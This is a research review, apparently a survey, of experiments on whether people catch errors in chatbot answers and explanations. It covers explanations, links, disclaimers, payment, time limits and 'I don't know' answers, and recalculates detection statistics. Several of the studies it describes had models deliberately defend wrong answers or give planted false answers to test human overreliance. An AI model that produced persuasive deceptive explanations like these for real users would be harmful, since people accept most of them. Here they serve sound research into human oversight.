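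The last two rows of the table are a calculation from the published averages. Let *e* be the error share, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate. Accurate judgments consist of detected errors and accepted correct answers, while accepted answers consist of missed errors and accepted correct answers:

accuracy = eD + (1 − e)(1 − F)

acceptance = e(1 − D) + (1 − e)(1 − F)

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the correct answers and leaves e(2D − 1), so:

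D = ½[1 + (accuracy − acceptance)/e]

For the explanation group, this gives ½[1 + (0.808 − 0.865)/0.30], or about 41%. Adding the two lines instead of subtracting one from the other gives the false-alarm rate. The results are approximate because the researchers dropped some responses from people who had not used the material they were given, which may have shifted the error share slightly from 30%.

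The calculated rates suggest that explanations changed people's response bias much more than their sensitivity. Sensitivity (d') was about 2.0 with the whole article, 1.9 with the passages and 1.8 with the explanations, though the last figure is uncertain because rounding can change d' a lot when the false-alarm rate is so close to zero. Bias (c) was 0.35, 0.07 and 1.15 respectively, which means that people with explanations were much more reluctant to reject an answer. If only 10% of the answers had been wrong and these rates had stayed the same, the explanation group would have missed about six in ten errors but still had the highest accuracy, at 92%, compared with 89% with the whole article and 84% with the passages.

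The design made it hard for explanations to help. Participants who saw explanations could not open the article, so they had nothing to check them against. The researchers had also instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. Anyone who believed this had a good reason to defer to the explanations. But the model sometimes failed to follow its instructions and explained why an answer was wrong. The researchers kept these explanations, so detection might have fallen below 41% if the model had always followed its instructions.

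The three groups were about equally accurate on simple answers, such as a location. The accuracy gap between people with explanations and people with the whole article appeared in lists and summaries, where a short text is more likely to leave out something important. Participants with explanations were no more confident in their own judgments than the others, but they trusted the AI that had written the answers more. They rated their trust at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for people with the article and 4.3 for people with the passages.

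### Adding reasons or links to the same answer

To find out what reasons add to an answer, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared answers that included reasons with the same answers without them in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 tasks, and in nine of those the person's final answer matched it. When participants tried all the questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why it might be wrong, they changed only three of 47 answers from wrong to right.

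For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 308 adults in the United States and gave each person eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. A fictitious assistant called Theta answered every question and got half wrong. Each answer came alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links, or with both an explanation and links. The researchers had GPT-4o write explanations supporting both right and wrong answers, and took the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine. The table gives the results, with d' and c calculated from the averages.

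| Added to the answer | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Links | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and links | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

Without links, people rejected correct answers more often than wrong ones, which is why d' is negative. The researchers chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, so the false answers tended to look more plausible than the true ones. This makes the detection rates lower than they would be for most questions, but the comparisons between rows are still informative.

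Explanations made people accept more answers, both correct and wrong. They raised c by about a quarter of a point whether or not there were links, and changed d' by less than 0.2 in either direction. Links raised d' by 0.3 to 0.5 and left c almost unchanged. Without links, participants rated how well the explanations justified the answers almost the same for wrong answers as for correct ones, at an average of 5.51 and 5.52 out of 7.

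Links helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one, and people opened at least one link in only about a quarter of the tasks that offered them. People who opened a link detected 37.0% of the wrong answers, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. As in the Alzheimer's study, this may be because more careful people opened more links. Even the people who opened a link missed 63% of the wrong answers.

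These links were unusually good, since all of them led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation by Liu and colleagues in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources and made statements that their sources did not support. Some participants also said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. Bad links would leave such readers worse off than no links, and others who clicked would find nothing useful.

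### Contradictions inside an explanation

People can spot a wrong explanation when it contradicts the answer it is meant to support. In Si and colleagues' experiment, among people who saw only an explanation and correctly rejected it, the most common reason was a contradiction, at 41%. In one case, GPT-3.5 said it was false that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York.

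Three of the 12 wrong explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People detected 30.3% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 16.7% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions were accidental and affected only three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons. Even so, people accepted about 70% of the answers that conflicted with facts in the same short paragraph.

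*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 15 verbal reasoning questions from the Watson–Glaser test, which employers use to assess critical thinking. GPT-5 wrote a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion for each question. For seven questions, the researchers made the conclusion wrong but left the analysis unchanged. The 24 participants worked in fields such as finance and healthcare. Everything they needed to catch the errors was on the screen.

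The team estimated detection rates of 25% for short responses (95% confidence interval 13% to 42%), 54% for medium ones (36% to 71%) and 31% for long ones (17% to 49%). The responses ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers see a possible "sweet spot" in the middle. The evidence for it is thin because the intervals overlap and there were only seven wrong responses across the three lengths, so one or two easy questions could have produced the peak. The low overall rates are more striking. With short responses, people rejected about 28% of the correct conclusions and 25% of the wrong ones, so their rejections did not separate wrong from correct. Some participants noticed that the reasoning seemed fine but the conclusion switched at the end.

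Reasons can also fail to support a conclusion without openly contradicting it. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated 20 real and fake news headlines on a five-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their rating. Half of the feedback was deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only the word "true" or "false", while others also saw reasons written by GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT.

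The 2024 preprint *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* estimates that a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding reasons increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, so most of the influence came from the verdict. When the reasons did not logically support the verdict, belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower, so people did notice some bad arguments. For true headlines, the logic of the reasons made no significant difference.

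Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, but this is less certain. They measured how far people moved their ratings, and someone who already leans towards the truth has less room to move towards it than away from it. They had not planned this comparison. They had also picked the most relevant of several candidate explanations for each headline, so the wrong ones were more polished than a typical model error. The preprint includes a second set of statements, drawn from trivia, but it mistakenly classifies one of them, "The black box in a plane is black", as true and treats an explanation that the box is orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange.

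### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of alternatives

Explanations also differ in how many possible answers they discuss. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Every case included a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

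| Format | GPT-4's first diagnosis correct | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong first diagnosis adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation that came with the wrong diagnosis was itself accurate.

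Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognize GPT-4's errors. The figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists adopted wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a single diagnosis that had hardly any explanation. Some of the overall advantage of step-by-step reasoning probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 made fewer mistakes in that format. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was correct. It was no longer significant when they looked only at cases that GPT-4 got either right or wrong in every format, although this left fewer cases in which the format could matter.

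The high overreliance on ranked lists is surprising, because seeing alternatives should remind doctors that the first diagnosis may be wrong. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 cases. The correct diagnosis appeared lower on the list in three of those seven, and radiologists had to think of it themselves in the other four. The researchers suggest that people can mistake five options for a complete set and become less likely to consider others. They also note that the brief justifications gave doctors little reasoning to evaluate.

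### Why explanations helped with logic questions

The experiments so far suggest that explanations either make people miss more errors or make little difference. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a clear benefit in one task. They gave 80 science and engineering students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, and paid them for each correct answer. Everyone saw ChatGPT-5's answers, four of which were wrong. Some also saw the model's explanation, one written by experts, or the model's probability for each of the four options.

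| Shown with the model's answer | Error recovery rate | Agreement with correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5% | 62.5% |
| Model's explanation | 47.5% | 89.2% |
| Expert's explanation | 36.2% | 68.3% |
| Probabilities | 35.0% | 55.0% |

The model's explanation raised both rates, whereas a shift in response bias would have raised one and lowered the other. Students who saw the model's explanations answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers and 60% for the model itself.

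Each group had only 20 students, with four wrong answers per student, so the recovery rates amount to 38 of 80 trials with the model's explanation and 22 of 80 without it. The paper also reports exactly the same test statistics for recovery as for overall accuracy, which suggests a copying error, so the reported significance of the difference in recovery is uncertain. However, agreement and accuracy both rose by a large amount, so the benefit is unlikely to be just chance.

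The same team found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people choose one of eight shapes to complete a pattern. Among 100 students, those who saw explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic, had the lowest recovery rate of the four groups with AI help (16.2%), and those who saw probabilities had the highest (37.5%). The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). In a separate experiment, 27 students solved puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer and then its explanation, which was either text or a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after they saw the answer, and 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

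The table sets these results beside the others.

| Task | What the explanation covered | What readers could check it against | Effect on catching errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false claims | One verdict | Nothing | Worse than with passages |
| Facts from articles | One answer | Nothing | Worse than with the article or passages |
| Factual questions | One answer | Links, in half of the tasks | Slightly worse than without it |
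| Radiology, step by step | One diagnosis | Scans and case description | About the same as with a single diagnosis |
| Visual puzzles | One option | The puzzle, in pictures | Lowest recovery, not significant |
| Law school questions | Every option | The question, in words | Better than without it |

The last row differs from the others in what the explanation covered. For the law school questions, the researchers asked the model to describe each of the four options and how it related to the argument, while for the puzzles they asked it to choose the best option and give a few lines of reasoning for that choice. When the model chose the wrong answer to a law school question, students could still read its comments on the right one and compare the two. Two-sided explanations similarly helped people reject wrong verdicts in Si and colleagues' experiment, although they also led people to reject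 more correct ones. The radiology lists show that alternatives are not enough if the right answer is often missing, whereas the law school options always included it.

Students could also check these explanations against the argument and the options on the page, since all three were in words. Participants in the experiment on extracted facts had no article to consult. In the puzzles everything was visible, but Cohen and colleagues suggest that students needed extra effort to translate a verbal explanation into shapes. The puzzles were also very hard. Students who worked without AI solved only 24.6% of them, so many probably lacked the skill to judge an explanation even if they understood it.

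Whether people read the sources they are given may matter more than whether they have them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a fact-checking experiment in which every claim came with two evidence passages. Explanations did not increase overreliance, and 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, while only three people never opened any. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, most people never opened a link, and explanations reduced detection. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) concludes that justifications need to include outside information suited to the subject if they are to help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

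People can still miss errors when they have material to check the answer against. In the experiment on response length, they could have caught every error by comparing the conclusion with the reasoning above it, but they usually didn't. That experiment had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show whether the explanations helped or hurt. People who saw both Wikipedia paragraphs and a wrong explanation did no better, and probably somewhat worse, than people who saw only the paragraphs.

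The origin of the errors explains less. Irons, Kim, Danry and their colleagues all told a model to defend answers the researchers had chosen, whereas the law school explanations accompanied the model's own mistakes. A model might defend its own mistakes less convincingly than an assigned answer, but the wrong verdicts on Wikipedia claims were also a model's own mistakes, and people accepted most of them.

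Part of the contrast between the puzzles and the law school questions comes from how the researchers scored and selected them. Someone who rejects a wrong answer and then guesses has a one-in-three chance of recovery on the law school questions, which have four options, but only a one-in-seven chance on the puzzles, which have eight. This lowers recovery on the puzzles for every group, so it can't explain why explanations did worse than probabilities there. The choice of puzzles might explain it. The explanations came from Claude and the probabilities from a specialized image model, and the researchers picked puzzles separately for each group so that the model helping that group got exactly four wrong. The explanation group may therefore have had harder puzzles, which makes the 16.2% weak evidence that explanations did any harm.

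The explanations therefore most plausibly helped on the law school questions because they covered each answer option and were easy to check, but the experiments don't show how much each feature contributed. Separating the two would require giving people one-sided and option-by-option explanations of the same questions, with and without the material needed to check them.

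## Experiments in which people solve problems with an assistant that is sometimes wrong

People usually use a chatbot to solve a problem rather than to rate its answers, and a wrong answer does harm when it ends up in their work. Experiments with a faulty assistant come closer to this situation. Participants answer questions with the help of a chatbot that researchers have made right on some questions and wrong on others. The researchers usually don't tell participants to look for mistakes, and they compare each final answer with the chatbot's advice.

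### Reasoning puzzles with an optional chatbot

Shaw and Nave used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Across the three experiments, 1,372 participants each worked on seven puzzles, for a total of 9,593 trials. Those with access to the chatbot could ask it anything in a chat window beside each puzzle, and could enter any answer they chose. When the chatbot was wrong, it gave the intuitive answer.

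The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, 121 of whom had no chatbot. The other 238 opened the chat in 54.4% of the trials in which its advice was correct and 52.8% of those in which it was wrong. After opening it, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. If rejecting the advice counts as flagging an error, the detection rate was 20.2% and the false-alarm rate 7.3%. That gives a sensitivity (d') of 0.62 and a response bias (c) of 1.14, so people were somewhat able to tell wrong advice from correct advice but had a strong tendency to accept either.

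People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. The last two figures include the many trials in which participants never opened the chat, so they understate the effect on people who read the advice. Suppose that participants who left the chat closed did as well as the group without a chatbot. If *x* is the accuracy of those who opened it and got wrong advice, then:

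31.5 = 0.472 × 45.8 + 0.528*x*

This makes *x* about 19%. The same calculation for correct advice gives about 92%. On this assumption, people who consulted the chatbot were hardly more accurate than the advice they received.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers to 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people without it, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Those who happened to face more wrong advice were not significantly less confident. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following wrong advice, while those who scored one standard deviation higher on a short intelligence test had about a quarter of the odds.

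### Payment and feedback

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave tested whether people would catch more errors if they had a reason to be careful. Of the 450 people they recruited online, about half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. The others got neither the bonuses nor the feedback. Everyone attempted one of the puzzles, at a random point, without the chatbot. The table compares these two groups with the first experiment. The last two rows are calculated from the published averages.

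| Measure | First experiment | Third, no payment or feedback | Third, payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 92.7% | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice | 79.8% | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Accuracy, chatbot right | 71.0% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy, chatbot wrong | 31.5% | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy, no chatbot | 45.8% | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| d' | 0.62 | 0.31 | 1.22 |
| c | 1.14 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

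Without payment and feedback, people rejected wrong advice only slightly more often than right advice, and the difference was not statistically significant. With payment and feedback, people rejected more than twice as much of the wrong advice and slightly less of the right advice. Their ability to tell wrong advice from right (sensitivity) rose about fourfold, while their overall tendency to accept or reject advice (response bias) changed little.

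Much of the gain probably came from people thinking harder about the puzzles, since payment and feedback also raised accuracy without the chatbot by 22 percentage points. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the paid group and about 12 in the unpaid group, compared with what people could do alone. The paid participants detected more errors, but they would also have solved more of the puzzles without advice, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy further.

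Feedback could also have helped by showing participants that the chatbot was unreliable, as in the experiment with the polite chatbot. Because the same participants received both payment and feedback, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

Participants in this experiment rated their confidence after every puzzle. Average confidence was 82.2 with the chatbot available and 77.5 without it, and it was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Still, each additional 10 points of confidence was associated with 22% higher odds of a correct answer.

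The 79.8% acceptance rate comes from the first experiment alone. The pooled rate of 73.2% also includes a small online replication, the second experiment, which gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle, and the third experiment, which included a paid group. About 80% is therefore the better estimate for an unhurried person with no special incentive. Participants who were paid and given feedback rejected wrong advice and solved the puzzle in 37.1% of trials, compared with 19.7% in the pooled data.

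### Following an error without being misled by it

People who follow wrong advice may have noticed a problem with it, and they might have made the same mistake without it. In the first experiment, people without a chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's planted error was the mistake people tend to make on each puzzle. Some of those who followed the chatbot would have given the same answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is therefore a better measure of the harm from the advice than the 80% acceptance rate.

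Other participants may have doubted the answer but used it because they had nothing better, or because they thought the puzzle was not worth more effort. The effect of payment and feedback fits this explanation, since people could reject many more wrong answers than they usually did. The confidence ratings count against it, because people who knowingly submitted a doubtful answer should have reported less confidence after wrong advice than after right advice, and on average participants did not.

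Participants may also reject a wrong answer without detecting the error. They rejected 7% to 12% of the right answers, so they probably rejected some of the wrong ones out of stubbornness or by chance. A person who has already solved the puzzle can keep that solution without finding the flaw in the chatbot's reasoning.

### When people can decline to answer

People who doubt an answer but have no better one can say they don't know. Shaw and Nave did not measure how often people do this, but it was the main outcome in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Few online texts mention such details, and the researchers chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost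 always got them wrong. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. A hedged guess such as "green?" counted as an answer.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the model declined 6%. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers saved in advance. In the repeat, the rates were 44% and 3%.

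The other three experiments added payment. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically instead of on request.

| Experiment | Payment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, confidence rated | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
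| Advice on request, confidence rated | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Advice on request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Advice on request | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatic advice | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatic advice | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without payment, people with AI answered nearly every question but got 9.2% right on average, compared with 27.5% for people without it. The model's wrong advice must have replaced many answers that people would otherwise have got right, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it when no money was at stake.

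Payment made people somewhat more cautious. They asked for advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the second payment experiment) and gave more correct answers when they had access to AI. The researchers had predicted that payment would make people decline more often and that AI would weaken this effect. They found no sign that AI weakened it, but payment raised the rate of declining by at most 9 percentage points, far too little to offset the effect of AI.

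Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if a person has a better than even chance of being right. In the second payment experiment, people without AI were right on about 46% of the questions they chose to answer and lost about half a cent per question overall. People with AI were right on about 17% of the questions they answered and lost about 6 cents per question overall.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. That follows only if participants could tell it was usually wrong, and they were neither told how reliable the model was nor given feedback. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. A participant used to models like these could reasonably expect the advice to help. The experiments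 show that people seldom recognized the false answers and often accepted a fluent reply over their own vague memory of a film. They leave open whether people would give up saying "I don't know" as often if they knew the adviser was poor.

### False answers about a video that people could watch

Unlike participants in the film experiments, those in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) had a source in front of them. The researchers gave 917 people in the United States and Britain three rounds of three questions, about the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the *Titan* submersible. Each answer was in one of three YouTube videos on the screen, which lasted less than a minute for some people and one to five minutes for others. A control group had only the videos, while the rest could also ask an assistant built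 on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For some of these people, the assistant was helpful in the first two rounds and then, without notice, gave plausible false answers in more than 90% of its replies in the third round.

Accuracy depended largely on whether people had watched the part of the video that contained the answer. When the assistant gave false answers, people who had watched that part were only 9 points less accurate than the control group with short videos and 5 points less accurate with long ones. Among people who had not watched it, accuracy fell to about 20%, 29 to 32 points below that of control participants who had not watched it either. In the round with false answers, people skipped the relevant part for 45% of the questions about short videos and 60% of those about long ones. Confidence stayed at around 4.5 out of 5 in all groups.

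The errors got through because many people never watched. Participants chose whether to watch, so the more careful ones were probably overrepresented among the watchers, but the contrast is still large enough to suggest that most people notice a false answer when they have just seen the true one.

Møller and colleagues also recorded how often people checked the assistant's answers. When the assistant was helpful, people asked it and then watched the relevant part of the video for 7.9% of the questions about short videos and 9.9% of those about long ones. When it was deceptive, they did so for 15.7% and 13.8%. The false answers evidently made some people suspicious, but only a few. Two rounds of good advice may have made people less careful. The share of questions for which they only asked the assistant grew by 15 to 17 percentage points between the first and third rounds, and the researchers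 stress that their results reflect trust built up by earlier help.

### Why puzzles and factual claims give different results

A puzzle contains everything needed to check its answer. If a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, anyone can rule out 10 cents for the ball by adding it to the $1.10 that the bat would then cost. But people can't work out the colour of a uniform in a film they have forgotten or never seen. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) left factual questions out of their experiment because people either know the answer or don't, and can't reason their way to it.

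Payment with feedback raised unaided accuracy on the puzzles from 42% to 64%. On the film questions, payment left unaided accuracy unchanged in two experiments and raised it from 28% to 33% in the third. The comparison is rough because only the puzzle solvers had feedback. But extra effort can help people solve a puzzle they would otherwise get wrong, whereas on a factual question without a source it can mainly make them more willing to decline or to trust their own memory.

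In the puzzles, the chatbot repeated a mistake that many people make by themselves, so to detect it they had to overcome their own intuition as well as question the chatbot's answer. Most film questions had no such tempting answer, and people without AI often admitted that they didn't know.

For these reasons, the 80% acceptance rate for wrong advice on puzzles is a poor estimate of how often people accept false facts. The puzzle rate reflects how many people work the problem through. Acceptance of a factual claim depends more on what people know and whether they consult a source, as in the video experiment.

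### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

Since people accept so much wrong advice, researchers have tried changing how advice is presented. Bo and colleagues recruited 400 Americans online. Each person answered two hard logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the law school admission exam, and estimated the number of beans in two photographed jars. People answered first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. Half of the advice on the LSAT questions was wrong.

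One group saw the advice unchanged. A second saw it with a disclaimer at the end that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw it with words highlighted to show the model's uncertainty, in pink where the model had given its choice of wording a probability below about 61% and in red where the probability was below about 37%. A fourth saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so people had to work the answer out.

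The researchers excluded trials in which a person's first answer already matched the advice. This removes trials in which the person had made the same mistake independently, so the rates are not directly comparable with those of Shaw and Nave. The table gives the results for the LSAT questions, with d' and c calculated from the published rates.

| Form of the advice | Rejected wrong advice | Rejected right advice | d' | c |
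|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44% | 34% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 56% | 29% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Highlighting | 62% | 48% | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Answer left implicit | 63% | 42% | 0.53 | −0.06 |

Highlighting made people reject more advice, both right and wrong, which is mostly a shift in response bias. Leaving the answer implicit had a similar effect, with perhaps a small gain in sensitivity. Only after the disclaimer did people reject wrong advice more often and right advice less often.

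But the evidence for the disclaimer is weak. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by dividing the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice. They compared this ratio with the ratio for unchanged advice 12 times, across both tasks and several definitions of following. Only the disclaimer on the LSAT questions had a p-value below 0.05 (p = 0.04), and one such result among 12 comparisons could easily arise by chance. The LSAT task also had only two questions.

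Neither the disclaimer nor anything else clearly improved performance in the bean task. When any movement towards the advice counted as following it, hiding the final number made people reject bad advice more often (43%, up from 15%), but also good advice (33%, up from 9%). Sensitivity was about 0.3 whether or not the number was hidden. With it hidden, people had to do a small calculation to find out what the model recommended, and some evidently didn't do it.

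None of this brought people close to the best result they could have achieved. On the LSAT questions, they were right 36.0% of the time before the advice and 46.1% after it. They would have reached 62.1% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the model had it. Their confidence was little help in choosing, since on average it rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than after they had made the right choice.

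### The standard ChatGPT warning

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the warning that ChatGPT users see, whereas Bo and colleagues wrote their own. It tells users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. In each of three cases, 186 fourth-year medical students chose between two diagnoses. They then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the diagnosis they had not chosen was correct, and could then change their answer. Half of the students saw the warning prominently displayed.

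The students switched in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.46 to 2.59, so the result is compatible with a sizeable effect in either direction. The students rarely took the advice even without the warning, which left little room for the warning to reduce switching. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already so low that a further warning could hardly reduce it.

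The result is weak evidence about error detection because the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses. The advice contradicted the student without being plainly wrong, so refusing to switch was not necessarily correct. Two differences between these students and Shaw and Nave's participants probably contributed to the low rate of switching. The students were working in a field they were studying, and they had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the chatbot before they had formed any view of the puzzle. The experiments don't separate the effects of these differences. The warning may have had one small effect. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others (p = 0.059).

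### Questions that make people examine a plan

Users can ignore a warning, so some designers make them answer a question before continuing. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested such questions on plans, the lists of steps that some AI systems show before or alongside their work. They gave 214 people in Britain and the United States five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, participants saw a plan and a finished draft, both by GPT-4o. Three of the five plans had a planted flaw, which carried over into the draft. One contained a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step, and one included irrelevant steps.

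Before giving written feedback on the AI's work, one group had to pick a step and identify an assumption behind it. A second had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third had to do both, and a fourth just clicked a button to proceed. The researchers counted a flaw as missed if a participant's feedback accepted the flawed work.

People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest flaws, and people who considered what might happen missed the most, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). Neither group differed significantly from the people who only clicked a button. The experiment therefore supports asking people to look for assumptions rather than to consider what might happen, but it doesn't show that either question is better than none.

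A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, conflicts with the raw data. In the raw data, the group that looked for assumptions gave the most accurate feedback. In the adjusted model, its odds of accurate feedback were less than half those of the group without questions. The model also shows people doing better on the flawed plans than on the sound ones, while the raw data show the reverse. A likely explanation is that the researchers coded accurate and inaccurate feedback the wrong way round in the model. In that case the adjusted analysis would favour the assumptions question, but the researchers interpret the figures as they stand.

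Even if the advantage is real, it may come from the wording of the assumptions rather than from the type of thinking the question requires. GPT-4o had written specific assumptions for each step of each plan, and choosing from these may have drawn participants' attention to the flawed steps. The what-if questions followed a fixed template. Participants judged the what-if questions more helpful, although the people who answered them missed the most flaws.

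## Experiments that limit the time for checking

People often have little time to check an answer. They may have a deadline for each answer, or a short total time for a task that they must divide between reading, checking and writing. They may also have plenty of time and hurry anyway. Researchers can randomly assign a deadline or a total time, so a difference between groups shows the limit's effect. They can't randomly assign the pace people choose, and people who choose to hurry may also know more about the subject or care less about the result.

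There is little direct evidence on time limits. Of the experiments described here, only Shaw and Nave's combined a language model's wrong answers with a randomly assigned limit, and its participants were solving puzzles rather than reviewing text. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) looked for recent experiments on thinking and learning that deliberately varied timing, for their paper *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, and found none that gave people a model but too little time. The rest of the evidence on deadlines comes from other kinds of AI, such as programs that classify reviews or count cells in images. The deadlines range from 10 seconds per image to the three or ten minutes that Wen and colleagues gave evaluators in an experiment described in a later section.

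### Thirty seconds per puzzle

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 485 people the same seven puzzles and optional chatbot as in their first. About half had 30 seconds for each puzzle, and the researchers counted an answer as wrong if time ran out. The others had no limit. As in the third experiment, everyone attempted one puzzle without the chatbot. In the table, "frequent users" are people who opened the chat at least twice.

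| Measure | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chat | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed right advice | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong advice | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Accuracy, no chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Frequent users' accuracy, chatbot right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Frequent users' accuracy, chatbot wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

The time limit made people worse at correcting wrong advice, though it did not make them follow it more often. Shaw and Nave report that, in a pooled analysis of all three experiments, the error recovery rate fell by about 12 percentage points under the limit, to 6.2%. This implies a rate of about 18% for people with neither a time limit nor payment. The share of trials in which people rejected wrong advice but still answered wrongly rose by about 8 points, to 13.8%. About three-quarters of rejections therefore led to the right answer without a limit, compared with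 fewer than a third under the limit.

The main reason may be that people had less time to solve the puzzle, not that the chatbot became more persuasive. Accuracy without the chatbot also fell, by 14 points, and anyone who opened the chat had to ask a question and read the reply within the same 30 seconds. In the pooled analysis, the time limit lowered accuracy by similar amounts whether the chatbot was absent (13.5 points), right (13.5 points) or wrong (11.3 points).

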